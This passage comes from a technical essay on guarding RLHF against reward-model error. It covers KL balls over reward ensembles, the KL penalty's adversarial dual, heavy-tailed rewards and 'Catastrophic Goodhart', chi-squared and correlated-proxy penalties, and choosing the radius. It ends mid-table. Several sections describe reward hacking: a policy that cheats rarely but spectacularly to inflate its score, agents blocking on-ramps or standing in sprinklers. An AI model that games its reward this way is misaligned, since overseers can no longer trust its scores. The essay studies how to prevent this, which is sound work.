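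Penalties for separate faults may not add up when the faults occur together. Suppose the true reward subtracts 1 point each for invented citations, flattery and padding. Each of three equally weighted reward models correctly subtracts 1 for a different one of these faults, but wrongly adds 0.6 for each of the other two. A response with one fault gets −1 from one model and 0.6 from the other two. Its average is slightly above the 0 that a faultless response gets, but a radius of 0.004 nats is enough to bring its worst-case expectation below 0.

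Every model gives a response with all three faults a reward of $-1 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 0.2$, so its worst-case value is 0.2 at any radius. The hedge ranks this response above a faultless one, although the faulty response's true reward is −3.

To catch a bad response, at least one reward model has to give the whole response a low score, whatever combination of faults it contains, and training searches for combinations that no model scores low. Adding enough reward models could ensure that every bad response gets a low score from at least one of them, but the added models also tend to lower $V$ for good policies, and the guarantee allows a loss of up to $J^*(\pi^*) - V(\pi^*)$. If the ensemble penalises every departure from the reference policy strongly enough, a large enough radius makes it best not to train at all.

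### Sets that reach outside the ensemble

The support limit comes from how KL measures distance, so another measure can remove it. Pearson's $\chi^2$ divergence has the same limit, but KL with its arguments swapped doesn't. If the constraint is $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q) \le C$, the adversary can put a share $1 - e^{-C}$ of the weight on anything, which is 39 per cent when $C$ is half a nat. Kuhn and colleagues describe two other options. A total variation set lets the probability of any event change by at most a fixed amount. Huber's contamination model, from robust statistics, assumes that a share $\varepsilon$ of the data comes from an arbitrary distribution.

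An adversary that can reach everything can also object to everything equally. Apply contamination to reward models, and suppose that scores must lie between $-m$ and $m$. For any policy, some reward function gives all of its responses $-m$, so the worst-case value is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mu - \varepsilon m$$

The deduction $\varepsilon m$ is the same for every policy, and multiplying by $1-\varepsilon$ doesn't change their order. So the rule selects the same policy as it would with no hedge, even though the set now allows for every possible error.

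Measuring rewards from the reference policy changes this result. The worst reward function then gives $-m$ to responses that training has made more likely and $m$ to those it has made less likely. If $g$ is the policy's mean improvement under $P$, its worst-case value is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,g - 2\varepsilon m\,\mathrm{TV}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where TV is the total variation distance between the two policies, averaged over prompts. Hedging against errors that nobody anticipated thus turns into a charge for leaving the reference policy. The charge depends on how far the policy moves and not on what the reward models know about its responses.

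The Wasserstein distance is a compromise. Kuhn and colleagues picture two distributions as piles of sand and measure the cost of moving one into the shape of the other. The adversary can move weight to reward functions outside $P$, but pays more the further away they are. (Wang and colleagues combine this kind of set with worst-case regret instead of worst-case reward.) Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features and the cost of a move is the ordinary distance between sets of weights. With a budget of $\rho$, the adversary can lower a policy's expected reward by

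$$\rho\,\|\bar z(\pi) - \bar z(\pi_{\text{ref}})\|$$

A KL ball around a normal distribution deducts more for features whose weights are poorly known. The Wasserstein set protects against errors that all the reward models share, but it deducts as much for relying on a feature that thousands of comparisons have tested as for relying on a poorly known one. Its protection also depends heavily on the chosen measure of distance between reward functions.

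It wouldn't solve the length example either. With length as the only feature, the worst-case value is proportional to $1 - \rho$ times the length, so it always rises or always falls as answers get longer. The rule could stop at 500 words only if the set included reward functions that start to fall beyond the data. If the adversary could choose any bounded reward function that matches the true one up to 500 words, the rule would stop at exactly 500 for a large enough bound, even if longer answers really were better.

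## Is this the same as the KL penalty already used in training?

No, although the notation makes them easy to confuse. The KL ball compares two sets of beliefs about the reward, and $C$ limits how far the adversary can shift weight among reward models. In the policy KL penalty, the comparison is between two ways of answering a prompt, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the penalty discourages the policy from moving away from the reference policy. With only one reward model, the ball serves no purpose, but training normally still includes the policy penalty.

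The policy penalty does have a worst-case interpretation of its own, with a different adversary.

### The adversary behind the policy penalty

Take a single prompt and let an adversary subtract an amount $\Delta(y)$ from the reward of each response. Negative amounts are allowed, and they raise the reward. The adversary has a budget:

$$\log E_{\text{ref}}\left[e^{\Delta(y)/\beta}\right] \le 0$$

The average is over the reference policy's responses, so a large reduction in a response's reward uses little of the budget if the reference policy rarely gives that response.

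To find the worst reduction, tilt the reference policy by $\Delta$. Let $\pi_\Delta = \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\Delta/\beta}/Z$, where $Z = E_{\text{ref}}[e^{\Delta/\beta}]$. Writing out the divergence of the trained policy from $\pi_\Delta$ gives

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_\Delta) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) - E_\pi[\Delta] + \beta\log Z$$

The left side is never negative, and the budget keeps $\log Z$ at or below zero, so $E_\pi[\Delta]$ can be at most $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The adversary reaches this limit with $\Delta(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$, which makes $Z$ equal to 1. Therefore

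$$\min_{\Delta}\ E_\pi[r - \Delta] = E_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The right side is the usual RLHF objective, and the worst reduction is the charge that Stiennon and colleagues subtracted from each score.

In the example from the first section, the reference policy gives short and long answers equally often, and the trained policy gives long ones 90 per cent of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the adversary lowers the reward for long answers by $\ln 1.8 \approx 0.59$ and raises it for short ones by $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$. The trained policy's average reward falls by $0.9 \times 0.59 - 0.1 \times 1.61 \approx 0.37$, which is its KL divergence from the reference policy. If the trained policy maximises the penalised objective, both lengths now have the same reward, so changing their proportions would not raise the average.

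Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, proved a general version of this duality, in which the best policy for a regularised objective also maximises the adversary's reward without the regulariser. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, worked out the budget and the worst reduction for KL and related divergences. Their $\beta$ is the inverse of the one here. They credit Pedro Ortega and Daniel Lee (2014) with the indifference result for single decisions. They also state the resulting guarantee that the policy earns at least its penalised score under any modified reward within the budget.

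### What each adversary can reach

The policy penalty's adversary can lower a response's reward even if no reward model gives it a low score. It can subtract up to $\beta\log(1/p)$ from the reward of a response that the reference policy gives with probability $p$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the limit is 0.07 for a response given half the time and 1.38 for one given once in a million times.

The KL penalty protects against some of the errors that the ball misses. In the previous section, three reward models all gave 0.2 to a response with invented citations, flattery and padding, and 0 to a faultless one, so no radius changed the order of the two responses. Suppose the reference policy gives the faulty response once in a million times and a faultless one otherwise. The optimal penalised policy multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and renormalises. With $\beta = 0.1$, the faulty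 response becomes 7.4 times as likely but is still very rare. With $\beta = 0.01$, it makes up about 99.8 per cent of answers. The protection therefore weakens quickly as $\beta$ falls. The penalty also limits a real improvement with the same score and rarity by the same amount.

The ball helps with responses that the reference policy already gives often. In the earlier example, response A gets 1 from all ten reward models, while response B gets 2 from eight of them and −1 from the other two. If the reference policy gives each half the time, a policy trained on the average score with $\beta = 0.1$ gives B 98 per cent of the time. The KL penalty can't subtract more than 0.07 from B's score, however low the two dissenting models score it. A ball with a radius of 0.1 nats lowers B's score to 0.81, which puts it below A's score of 1.

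Both can be used together. One adversary then reweights the reward models and the other subtracts $\Delta$. Their effects add because expected reward is linear in the weights and in $\Delta$.

### Almost any penalty has an adversary

The duality doesn't justify the policy penalty in particular, because the theorem by Husain and colleagues applies to any concave objective that satisfies a mild continuity condition. For example, a policy trained with a fixed penalty for every letter "e" in its answers would also be optimal against an adversary, one that can only lower the reward by that amount per "e".

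The same policy can have two different adversaries. If the reference policy is uniform, rewarding entropy (randomness in the policy's choices) selects the same policy as penalising KL, because the two objectives differ only by a constant. But Brekelmans and colleagues show that the adversary implied by the entropy bonus can only raise rewards, which is not what robustness usually means. An earlier analysis along those lines concluded that stronger regularisation might make policies less robust. With KL, by contrast, a stronger penalty covers a larger set of rewards.

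So the existence of an adversary is no argument for a penalty. What matters is whether the adversary's options resemble the errors that reward models actually make. For KL this can be made precise. If $r^*$ is the true reward, putting $\Delta = r - r^*$ into the identity above gives

$$E_\pi[r^*]\ \ge\ E_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \beta\log E_{\text{ref}}\left[e^{(r-r^*)/\beta}\right]$$

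The last term is how much the guarantee weakens when the true reward lies outside the budget. Errors that average zero under the reference policy always exceed the budget, unless they are zero everywhere. If they are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, the term equals $s^2/(2\beta)$. When $s = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that is 1.25, which is a large loss. For some other error distributions, the average of the exponential is infinite at every $\beta$, and the inequality then guarantees nothing.

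### When a tiny KL permits an enormous score

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the failure in this case is real, not just a weakness of the inequality. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if its upper tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target, some policies have an average learned reward above it and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. When the heavy tail comes from the error and the true reward is light-tailed, the true reward of such policies approaches a value no higher than the reference policy's.

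The trick is to cheat rarely and spectacularly. Suppose the learned reward overrates a response by more than $n$ with probability $n^{-3}$ under the reference policy. Take $n$ to be a million, and let the new policy give such a response once in 100,000 times, and otherwise behave as before. Its average score rises by about 10 or more. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is

$$10^{-5}\left(\ln\frac{10^{-5}}{10^{-18}} - 1\right) \approx 0.0003 \text{ nats}$$

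Nearly all its answers are the same as before, so its true reward has hardly changed. (A heavy lower tail across *reward models* makes the worst case over the ball infinite by the same arithmetic. There it makes the adversary too strong, whereas here the adversary is too weak.)

With light tails, any limit on KL also limits the learned reward, and the gain over the reference policy vanishes as KL goes to zero. If the error is also independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the expected true reward of the optimal policy without limit. That theorem depends heavily on independence, which Kwa and colleagues acknowledge real reward models seem to violate. The earlier length example clearly violates it, since the error there grows where quality falls.

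They also checked the tails of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters (based on Pythia) and one with 7 billion (Starling). Starling's scores looked roughly normally distributed on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, as did the smaller model's scores on 30,000 strings of random tokens. Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous. Since sampling rarely reaches the far tail, they also searched directly for token sequences that Starling scored highly. A policy that used the best sequence 1 per cent of the time would gain only about 0.02 in reward, which is very little for a KL divergence of about 13 nats. This is good evidence against the catastrophic case for those models. However, a stronger search might have found worse sequences, and light-tailed scores only suggest that the errors are light-tailed.

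Even with heavy tails, the theorem shows that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think the danger is greater when a training run adjusts $\beta$ to hold KL at a target, as some do. To cheat more severely at the same KL, the policy must either cheat less often or give up some quality, and once the score is large, giving up quality lowers it less. A bounded reward prevents the problem but, like the clipping described earlier, no longer distinguishes between extreme outcomes.

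An earlier post, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, predicts that heavy tails will be more common when rewards come from open-ended environments. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and agents that exploit errors in a physics simulator often get values thousands of times larger than normal. A chatbot's reward model may therefore be a poor guide to the rewards used for agents.

The obvious follow-up is to change the divergence. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL with the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha > 1$:

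$$D_\alpha(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log E_{\text{ref}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\alpha}\right]$$

They consider tails that shrink like $e^{-t^\theta}$, which are heavy when $\theta$ is below 1, and prove that a fixed Rényi budget keeps reward inflation finite. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the reward grows at most like $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$. In their experiments, with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with token-level attacks on the reward model, higher-order Rényi penalties reduced the inflation and kept the learned reward closer to a gold reward than KL did.

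### Charging for the ratio instead of its logarithm

The Rényi divergence of order 2 equals $\log(1 + \chi^2)$, where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) = E_\pi\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right] - 1$$

KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, whereas $\chi^2$ averages the ratio itself. For a response that training has made a thousand times more likely, the logarithm is 6.9 and the ratio is 1,000. The rare cheat in the example above has a KL of 0.0003 nats but a $\chi^2$ of about 100 million. Because $\chi^2$ averages the ratio itself, it also limits the effect of heavy-tailed errors. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, moving from the reference policy to $\pi$ can raise the average error by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ times the error's standard deviation, so the error needs only a finite variance, not a finite exponential moment.

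Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, compare methods by how much data they need. Their coverage coefficient for a policy is $E_\pi[\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}]$, which equals $1 + \chi^2$. As before, a good pessimistic method only needs comparisons that cover the policy one hopes to match. Standard KL-regularised training, which they don't consider effectively pessimistic, may need comparisons that cover every policy it could choose. Several groups had proposed adding a term that imitates the reference policy's answers as a form of pessimism, but this doesn't achieve the better guarantee in general either.

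Huang and colleagues' alternative is a one-line change to direct preference optimization, which treats $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the policy's implied reward. The new version uses $\beta(z + \log z)$, where $z = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which corresponds to a mixture of the $\chi^2$ and KL penalties. Suppose one response keeps its reference probability, and another has a learned reward $10\beta$ higher. Under the KL penalty alone, the second response's probability grows by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000. Under the mixture, $z + \log z$ must rise from 1 to 11, so the factor is about 8.8, and a mistakenly high score therefore distorts the policy much less. The guarantee assumes that some reward function explains the annotators' choices, and they prove that no guarantee as strong is possible for arbitrary preferences.

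### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) derive the chi-squared penalty from a definition of reward hacking. They argue that people choose a proxy because it tracks the true reward on familiar behaviour. They therefore require the two rewards to have a positive correlation $\rho$ on the reference policy's behaviour, and require nothing elsewhere. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy gives a policy with lower true reward than the reference policy.

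Let $g$ be the policy's improvement in the learned reward over the reference policy, and $G$ its improvement in the true reward, each in units of that reward's standard deviation under the reference policy. Their theorem is

$$G\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\rho}\left(g - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Maximising the right side means maximising the learned reward minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, with a coefficient $\lambda$ that shrinks as the correlation rises.

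Correlation is a weaker assumption than it may sound. A correlation of 0.8 is compatible with an error of 600 standard deviations on a response that the reference policy gives once in a million times, because such a rare response hardly affects the correlation. The penalty has to be steep to allow for such errors. With many prompts, a positive correlation can also arise just because some prompts are easier than others, which doesn't help a policy that can't choose its prompts.

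For tasks with several steps, they compute $\chi^2$ between *occupancy measures*, the distributions of states and actions that each policy produces over time. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step than the reference policy can have almost identical action probabilities, yet push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives one response, penalising differences in occupancy measures is the same as penalising differences in actions.

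The experiments used five environments:

- In traffic control, the proxy rewards average speed, and the policy learned to block on-ramps so that highway traffic could flow.
- The pandemic proxy leaves out the political cost of lockdown decisions.
- For blood glucose, the proxy puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health.
- A robot that waters tomatoes can stand in a sprinkler, from which all the tomatoes appear watered.
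- In the language-model task, a small reward model is the proxy and a larger one stands in for the true reward.

Without regularisation, every policy did worse than its reference policy. In the language-model task, the true reward fell from 16.37 to 9.16. It was 16.81 with a KL penalty and 16.94 with a $\chi^2$ penalty, but that difference is smaller than the spread of the KL results across random seeds (0.27). For blood glucose, penalising occupancy rather than actions mattered far more than which divergence was used. Both action penalties left the policy slightly below the reference policy, while both occupancy penalties improved on it by about a third. For each method, these figures use the coefficient that gave the best true reward, which nobody can observe in a real application.

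### The worst reward with a given correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues derive their penalty from a lower bound. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) instead solve the worst case exactly. Their adversary may choose any reward function that has a fixed mean and variance and has correlation $\rho$ with the learned reward under the reference policy. Unlike the KL ball, this set does not require an ensemble of reward models.

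The solution is easiest to see by splitting the reward in two. With everything standardised, any permitted reward is $\rho\,\tilde r + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,u$, where $\tilde r$ is the learned reward and $u$ is uncorrelated with it. The policy's improvement on the first part is $\rho g$. The adversary controls $u$, and can exploit only the part of the policy's shift that doesn't follow $\tilde r$, which has squared size $\chi^2 - g^2$. The policy therefore maximises

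$$\rho\,g - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}$$

This is also a lower bound on $G$ if the true reward is in the set. With $\rho = 0.8$, $g = 1$ and $\chi^2 = 1.5$, it guarantees an improvement of 0.38, compared with 0.33 from the earlier bound. But both bounds are positive under the same condition, $g > \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}$, so they certify the same policies as improvements. The condition is demanding. The largest possible $g$ for a given $\chi^2$ is $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, and the policy must obtain at least 92 per cent of that when the correlation is 0.4, or 44 per cent when it is 0.9.

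The team tested the method in the same five environments. For each environment, they trained policies for a range of correlations and reported choosing the one with the best worst-case return. The table compares the true rewards with those of ORPO, Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm. Higher is better.

| Environment | Chosen $\rho$ | Reference policy | ORPO | Worst-case method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
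| Traffic | 0.3 | −1,004 | −666 | −750 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | 0.9 | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 |
| Tomatoes | 0.4 | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 |
| Language model | 0.4 | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 |

The worst-case method beat the reference policy every time but beat ORPO only twice, although ORPO had an advantage because its coefficient was selected using the true reward. An ensemble of reward models, which the team tried only in the language-model task, reached 16.12. A variant that assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features did better still in the pandemic task, at −9.9, but its advantage shrank when the evaluation used features it had not been given.

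Liu and colleagues mainly claim better worst-case performance, and their method usually does beat the alternatives on that measure. I would interpret this cautiously, because every worst-case return they report for it in the four environments with full results is negative, and a policy that copied the reference policy would score exactly zero. The training therefore didn't find the best policy by its own criterion, and the lower bound can't explain why the true reward improved. Part of the difficulty is that the method needs the probability ratio between the trained policy and the reference policy, which a separate neural network has to estimate.

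The results depended heavily on $\rho$. Across those four environments, with nine values of $\rho$ in each, the policy had a lower true reward than the reference policy in 23 of the 36 cases. With its coefficient set from the same correlations, ORPO did worse than the reference policy in 21. The method worked in traffic only at 0.3 and 0.4, and in pandemic and blood glucose only at 0.7 and above. At 0.1 the blood-glucose policy scored −169, about twice as bad as the reference policy, even though low values should in theory be the safest because they allow for the worst proxies. The selection rule did not always explain the choice of $\rho$ either. For tomatoes, 0.2 had a better worst-case return than 0.4, which had the highest true reward.

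One practical advantage of a correlation over the radius of a KL ball is that it can be measured. Liu and colleagues suggest obtaining true rewards for a sample of the reference policy's behaviour, computing a confidence interval for the correlation, and using the lower end. With 100 independent samples and a measured correlation of 0.6, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.71.

### Where the ball and the policy penalty meet

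For one particular nominal distribution, the KL ball over reward models does become a policy penalty, with $\chi^2$ in place of KL. Consider a single prompt, and suppose the error in each response's estimated reward is normal, independent of the others, and has variance $v/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. This is roughly what would happen if annotators rated responses sampled from the reference policy and a rating of one response revealed nothing about any other. The policy's improvement over the reference policy then has variance

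$$\sum_y \left(\pi(y) - \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\right)^2 \frac{v}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = v\,\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

By the formula for normal distributions, a ball of radius $C$ lowers the expected improvement by $\sqrt{2Cv}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$. This is the penalty in *Correlated Proxies* with $\lambda = \sqrt{2Cv}$.

Real reward models do generalise from one response to another, and this makes the two hedges behave differently. An unusual answer may differ from the usual ones only in features that annotators have compared thousands of times, such as accuracy and politeness. A ball over last-layer weights then lowers the answer's reward very little, while a penalty on $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ still applies in full because the answer is rare.

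## How large must the radius be?

The radius $C$ sets how cautious the hedge is. At zero the hedge does nothing, and at a large enough value it ranks policies by their worst reward model alone. There is no settled way to choose a value in between. Watson and Holmes call calibration an open problem, and Robert and Rousseau suspect that the difficulty comes from KL balls being so abstract, since few people have an intuition for the size of a divergence in nats. Most methods therefore tie the radius to something more familiar, such as a statistical test or a biased coin. For a learned reward, the important quantity is how far optimisation can push the score above the true reward, but most of these methods were designed for other problems.

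### Doubts that data could not settle

Economists usually guard against alternatives that their data could not rule out. Hansen and Sargent (2005), in *Recursive robust estimation and control without commitment*, justify the KL ball by arguing that models with a small divergence from the fitted one are statistically hard to tell apart from it. They measure this difficulty with a *detection-error probability*, which is how often someone picks the wrong model by choosing whichever of two makes the data more probable, averaged over the cases where each model is true.

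Suppose an economist has 200 quarters of growth figures, independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The alternative model lowers average growth by $\delta$. The test picks the model whose mean is closer to the sample average, so it errs with probability $\Phi(-\delta\sqrt{200}/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An error rate of 10 per cent corresponds to $\delta = 0.18$ points. The KL divergence between the two models is then $200 \times \delta^2/2$, or 3.3 nats over the whole sample. For any shift in a normal mean, the relation is

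$$\text{detection error} = \Phi\left(-\sqrt{C/2}\right)$$

An error rate of 20 per cent corresponds to 1.4 nats, and one of 5 per cent to 5.4.

In practice, economists fix a penalty per nat, compute the worst-case model, and then check how easily a test could detect it. If detection is too easy, the adversary was too extreme, so they raise the penalty and start again. Balter and Pelsser (2015), in *Quantifying Ambiguity Bounds Through Hypothetical Statistical Testing*, dislike having to repeat this for every decision problem. (Their summary also reverses the check, rejecting a penalty when the error probability is too high.) They set the radius in advance instead. An alternative counts as plausible if a test that wrongly rejects the baseline 5 per cent of the time would detect the alternative less than 80 per cent of the time. For normal models this gives

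$$C = \tfrac12\left(1.64 + 0.84\right)^2 \approx 3.08 \text{ nats}$$

If the required detection rate is 50 per cent, the 0.84 becomes zero and the radius is 1.35 nats, the same as for a one-sided 95 per cent confidence bound.

Their test is hypothetical and uses future data. They argue that past data were already used to build the baseline model, so they can't also be used to judge how wrong the model might be. The user chooses a horizon over which the world should stay stable, and a longer horizon means more future data and a smaller allowance per year.

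The natural test of a learned reward uses comparisons between responses. If the nominal distribution predicts an even split between two responses and the alternative predicts 55 to 45, each comparison contributes 0.005 nats, so it takes about 615 comparisons to reach 3.08 nats. But this calculation concerns predicted choices, while the ball in this method contains beliefs about the reward function. There is only one true reward function and nobody observes it, so a radius of 3.08 nats around those beliefs doesn't correspond to any test anyone could run.

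A more serious problem is that existing comparisons may not reveal the errors that matter. In the earlier length example, reward functions that differ only on answers longer than 500 words predict the same choices on all the training answers, so a test between them is no better than chance with any amount of such data. In that case, detectability doesn't limit how wrong the reward could be.

Balter and Pelsser's forward-looking version suggests a better use of the idea. If a team plans to collect 600 fresh comparisons of the *trained policy's* answers before going further, the hedge only has to cover errors that this check would probably miss. The check should catch many of the other errors, since it tests the kind of answers the policy now gives.

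### Coins and weights

Robert McCulloch proposed in 1989 to translate any KL divergence into a comparison between a fair coin and a biased one. His formula gives the biased coin's probability of heads as

$$q = \tfrac12\left(1 + \sqrt{1 - e^{-2C}}\right)$$

which solves $\mathrm{KL}(\text{fair}\,\|\,\text{biased}) = C$. The order matters. In the ball, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ has the adversary's distribution first, so McCulloch's coin describes a lopsided $P$ that the adversary can bring back to even odds. Starting from an even $P$ and asking how lopsided $Q$ can become requires the reverse divergence, which never exceeds $\ln 2$.

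| Radius $C$ (nats) | Most lopsided $P$ that the adversary can bring to 50:50 | Most lopsided $Q$ if $P$ is 50:50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 60:40 | 60:40 |
| 0.1 | 71:29 | 72:28 |
| 0.5 | 90:10 | 95:5 |
| 1 | 96.5:3.5 | 100:0 |
| 3.08 | 99.95:0.05 | 100:0 |

The middle column is the useful one for reward models. With a radius of half a nat, the adversary can raise the weight on a group of dissenting models from 10 to 50 per cent. With Balter and Pelsser's 3.08 nats, it can raise a group to 50 per cent from a starting weight of only 0.05 per cent.

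The coin helps people interpret a radius but not choose one. Watson and Holmes also doubt that it translates well to continuous distributions. Robert and Rousseau suggest setting limits on a quantity that people understand and deriving the neighbourhood from those limits. For example, if 20 per cent of an ensemble objects to a response and the designers find it plausible that the right figure is 50 per cent, the radius should be at least 0.22 nats. This is a reasonable way to express doubt about a known disagreement, but it doesn't help with objections that nobody has thought of.

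When $P$ is a set of samples, Watson and Holmes suggest several ways to check the weights after tilting. One can plot the weights, compute their variance or a measure of inequality, or plot the tilted distribution of a parameter with a clear meaning. They suggest that the largest radius worth considering is the one at which 1 per cent of the samples hold 99 per cent of the weight.

That limit is very loose. Moving 99 per cent of the weight onto 1 per cent of the samples requires at least

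$$0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.01} + 0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.99} \approx 4.5 \text{ nats}$$

An ensemble of ten reward models reaches its minimum at a radius of 2.3 nats, so the check can never stop it. If $P$ is normal and the samples are unlimited, the limit is 10.8 nats, which corresponds to 4.65 standard deviations. With a thousand samples, the limit can't exceed 6.9 nats. The answer therefore depends a good deal on the number of samples.

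The check is still worth making because it shows when an estimate depends on only a few samples. Robert and Rousseau add that a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee well-behaved weights, since two distributions can be close in KL and still have very different tails. But both points concern the reliability of the computation, which could be perfect even if the radius is far too small.

### Radii that shrink as data accumulate

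Another family of methods sets the radius from sampling error. Balter and Pelsser describe one by Aharon Ben-Tal and colleagues, who work out how far observed frequencies typically fall from the true probabilities. With $m$ possible outcomes and $N$ observations, $2N$ times the KL divergence approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $m-1$ degrees of freedom, so a set that contains the truth 95 per cent of the time has radius

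$$C = \frac{\chi^2_{m-1,\,0.95}}{2N}$$

For a choice between two responses, this is $1.92/N$. A hundred comparisons give 0.019 nats, and ten thousand give 0.00019.

Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2024), in *Decision Making under the Exponential Family*, build similar sets from a Bayesian posterior. One of their sets contains every distribution of outcomes whose KL divergence from the fitted models, averaged over the posterior, is at most $\epsilon$. To guarantee that the worst-case expectation is no better than the true one, $\epsilon$ must be large enough for the set to include the true distribution.

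The calculation is short for a normal distribution with known variance, $n$ observations and a flat prior. If $\hat\theta$ is the sample mean and $\theta^*$ the true mean, the required radius is

$$\epsilon^* = \frac{(\theta^* - \hat\theta)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2n}$$

The second term is the posterior's spread, and the set is empty if the radius is smaller than this. The first term also averages $1/(2n)$, so the required radius averages $1/n$. But $\theta^*$ is unknown, so Dellaporta and colleagues suggest estimating $\epsilon^*$ from the data. In their inventory experiments, they tried 24 radii between 0.001 and 1 and reported the whole trade-off between average cost and its variance.

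All these radii shrink to zero as the number of comparisons grows. According to Kuhn and colleagues, this is right when the reference distribution converges to the true one. It does so if sampling is the only source of error, but not if the reward model is misspecified. Suppose a reward model computes the same features for two responses, and therefore always predicts an even split, while annotators prefer one of them 60 per cent of the time. The divergence between the actual and predicted choices is 0.020 nats however many comparisons there are, so a ball of radius $1.92/N$ around the prediction no longer contains the true distribution after about 95 comparisons.

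Some experimental evidence points to the same weakness. *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) puts KL balls around fitted parametric models and considers several ways to set their size. With limited data, its method did better than a Wasserstein set around the raw data when the parametric family was right, but worse when the family was wrong.

For a ball around the posterior over rewards, the effect is even stronger. Suppose the posterior for some quantity has variance $v/n$ and its centre is off by a fixed bias $b$. For the ball to reach the truth, the adversary must move the mean by $b\sqrt{n/v}$ standard deviations, which takes

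$$C = \frac{n\,b^2}{2v} \text{ nats}$$

The required radius grows in proportion to the amount of data, because more data narrows the posterior around a wrong answer. In the earlier example of a "fake impression of robustness", with $v = 1$, $n = 10{,}000$ and an estimate off by 1, the radius must be 5,000 nats. No method based on detection or sampling error would give a radius anywhere near that large.

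### Covering a bad case

Suppose first that nobody has optimised the policy, and that $P$ gives probability $p$ to some bad case, such as a group of reward models that rate the policy poorly. As shown earlier, a radius of $\log(1/p)$ lets the adversary treat that case as certain, so the worst-case value is no higher than the policy's average reward in it. This radius is 3.0 nats if $p$ is 5 per cent, 4.6 if it is 1 per cent and 6.9 if it is 0.1 per cent. Dellaporta and colleagues' criterion gives the same radius if the unknown is the reward function itself. The true distribution then puts all its weight on one function, and if that function has probability $p$ under $P$, the true distribution's divergence from $P$ is exactly $\log(1/p)$.

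A smaller radius is enough for a normal distribution. A radius of 1.35 nats subtracts 1.64 standard deviations from the mean, which reaches the fifth percentile. Reaching the average over the worst 5 per cent, which is 2.06 standard deviations below the mean, takes 2.1 nats. The full $\log 20 = 3.0$ nats subtracts 2.45 standard deviations, more than either target requires, because that radius has to work for every distribution.

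A radius of 1.35 nats seems a sensible default, comparable to commonly used confidence bounds, if $P$ is normal with the right spread and the policy was chosen without looking at the scores. Training violates the last condition by design, because it uses the scores to choose the policy.

### What selection adds

Take $n$ responses of equal true quality, whose scores have independent, normally distributed errors $e_i$ with standard deviation $s$. We keep the response with the highest score. For any positive $\lambda$,

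$$e^{\lambda E[\max_i e_i]} \ \le\ E\left[\max_i e^{\lambda e_i}\right] \ \le\ \sum_i E\left[e^{\lambda e_i}\right] = n\,e^{\lambda^2 s^2/2}$$

The first step is Jensen's inequality, and the second holds because a maximum of positive numbers can't exceed their sum. Taking logarithms and choosing the best $\lambda$ gives

$$E\left[\max_i e_i\right] \le s\sqrt{2\log n}$$

The hedge subtracts $s\sqrt{2C}$ from the expected reward of a response whose reward has standard deviation $s$ under $P$. If $s$ matches the size of the actual errors, a radius of $C = \log n$ cancels, on average, the inflation from choosing the highest-scoring of $n$ candidates. For a thousand candidates this radius is 6.9 nats, about five times the 1.35 nats that would be enough for a response chosen without regard to its reward.

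The bound is somewhat loose. The table shows the winner's actual average error, the smallest radius that covers it, and the KL divergence of best-of-$n$ sampling from the reference policy.

| Candidates $n$ | Average error of the winner | Radius needed | $\log n$ | KL from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54$s$ | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
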